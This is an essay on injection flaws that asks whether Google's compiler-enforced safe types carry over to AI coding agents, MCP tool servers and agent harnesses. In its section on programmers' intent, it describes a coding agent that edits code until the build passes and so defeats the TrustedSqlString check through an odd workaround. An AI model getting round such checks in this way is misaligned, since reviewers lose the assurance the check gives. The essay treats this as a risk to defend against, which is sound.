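The same approach has worked against memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of the computer's memory. Around 2019, Android's developers began writing most new code in languages that rule these errors out. According to Kern, memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though most of the old code stayed the same. Kern also describes a large drop in the memory errors themselves, not just in their share. Restricting new code therefore seems to bring much of the benefit,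 which is encouraging for companies that can't afford to rewrite everything.

Google's method depends on conditions that few companies have. Most of its large services are in one repository with one build system, so a small security team can set rules for thousands of developers.

Escaping values automatically is not enough by itself. PHP's magic quotes did this, but they escaped values before anyone knew which interpreter would read them. Google's templates also escape automatically, but they choose the escaping at the point where each value is inserted. Prepared statements work correctly but are optional, since most libraries also offer a function that accepts any string and is often quicker to type.

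### When a model is the programmer

Models now write much of the code that accesses databases. When a model writes an application, the code goes through the same compiler as a person's code, so Google's method should apply almost unchanged. A rejected build can even suit a coding agent well, because Google's error messages name the safe function to use instead, and the agent can use them to correct the line within seconds.

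Models already avoid injection flaws fairly well. Rashidi's pattern matching found no SQL built by joining strings in 52 samples from open-weight models. But at the 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.6 percent. At that rate, an application with 100 queries would contain five or six flaws. A compiler check finds them all with little effort, so the models' record is a weak reason to leave it out.

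The method assumes that programmers mean well. Kern mentions that a determined programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` by rebuilding an untrusted string, one character at a time, from constants in the source code. Google hasn't found this to be a problem, because the code would look so obviously wrong that a trusted developer is very unlikely to write it.

This is less clearly true of a coding agent. An agent that edits a program until the build succeeds may reach a strange workaround with no harmful purpose, because the workaround compiles. A company that relies on such types should therefore keep the list of exceptions and the settings that switch the check on out of the agent's control, and have somebody else review any change to them.

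### Flaws that leave no record

Counts of flaws in agent software are small so far. Command injections made up 29 percent of the CVE records that He and colleagues found for MCP servers, but there were only 24 records, so new reports from a single researcher could quickly change the proportion.

The known cases in tool servers mostly resemble the older ones in websites. A programmer wrote a fixed line of code that joined a field to a shell command, as in git-mcp-server. A build rule that forbids functions that start a shell would have caught that line before release, whichever model later called the tool. The evidence from Google is directly relevant to this part of an agent system.

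An agent could write commands that cause accidental injections every day without any of them appearing in the CVE database. For example, an agent might put backticks around `date` in a commit message, and Bash would run it as a command. No product contains a faulty line that a researcher could report or a developer could patch, and the agent may write the next message correctly.

Logs of agent sessions are a better source for such errors. In these logs, 0.18 percent of shell calls had parse errors in the model's own text, a rate that excludes faulty commands that ran without an error message. A website whose forms failed at a similar rate, one submission in 500, would seem badly broken to its owner but might never appear in a security database.

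### Which remedies carry over

The table compares the main remedies. The entries on agents are judgements based on how the remedies work, because most published figures concern ordinary software.

| Remedy | What it removed | What remained | Do its conditions hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and code review | Some flaws | A steady supply of new ones | Partly. Better models and prompts reduce errors, but can't supply missing information about the path |
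| Escaping on arrival (magic quotes) | Some beginners' SQL injections | Stray backslashes, and values escaped for the wrong interpreter | No. The same text may go to a shell, a database and a web page |
| Optional prepared statements | Injection through the values that programmers bind | Queries that programmers still join by hand | Only if the tool has a separate field for values and the model uses it |
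| Query types that the compiler enforces | All reported SQL injection in hundreds of Google applications | Exceptions that experts must review | Yes for the code of a tool, no for queries the model writes during a task |
| Strict templates, sanitizers and Trusted Types | About 90 percent of cross-site scripting in Google's core products | Old components, bugs in sanitizers | Largely, when an application displays a model's reply |
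| Argument vectors | Parsing by a shell | Values that look like options, batch files on Windows | Yes for typed tools, no for a general shell tool |

Grammar-constrained decoding is not in the table because it is too new to have a record of this kind. The closest method listed is the compiler check, since both reject text before an interpreter runs it. But when a compiler rejects a bad query, the programmer has to write another, whereas a decoder makes the model continue the same query, which could shorten the surname O'Brien to "O".

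The row on templates is the most encouraging for agents. *Securing the Tangled Web* recommends treating every string as potentially unsafe, wherever it came from, and escaping or checking it when the page uses it. A chat window can therefore treat a model's reply like the user's profile in Kern's example, and send it through a sanitizer that permits bold type and headings. Protection then doesn't depend on how well the model escapes text, though the sanitizer's developer still has to decide what to do about images, as EchoLeak showed.

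### Text that exists only at run time

The comparison with Google does not hold for queries because of when they are written. A programmer at Google writes the query before any customer's data reaches the program, so the compiler can check it once and the result holds for every surname that arrives later. An agent with a general query tool reads O'Brien's name first and then writes a query around it. If its tool accepted only `TrustedSqlString`, it would have to reject every query, even the correct ones, because none of that text was in the source code when the program was built.

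One might try to restore the old order by compiling what the model writes. In Cloudflare's design, for instance, the model writes a short TypeScript program that calls tools, and a type checker could insist that every query in it be a constant. But this query is a constant too:

```
"SELECT id FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'"
```

The model has copied the name into the source code, and the type checker cannot distinguish it from the rest of the query. Constants in a program that people write in advance exist before the data does, but when a model writes the program in the middle of a task, a constant can contain anything the model has read.

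CaMeL comes closer to Google's conditions because its privileged model writes the plan without seeing the emails or files that the plan will process. Text from those sources can't end up in the plan's constants. Names from the user's request still can end up there, so the full guarantee would require the harness to remove them first and pass them as separate values.

The record has the least evidence on shell injection. Kern lists it among the flaws that safe types can prevent, but Google's figures cover only cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Yet coding agents use the shell more than any other interpreter, and shell injection flaws are among those that attackers exploit most often.

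Developers of agent harnesses are well placed to fill this gap. Like Google's security team, they maintain one piece of software for many others, and a fix to the code that passes commands to the shell reaches every user with the next update. They also have logs, so a developer who moved commit messages from a command string to a typed field could count damaged messages before and after the change. Those counts would provide the kind of evidence about the shell that Google published about web pages in 2014.
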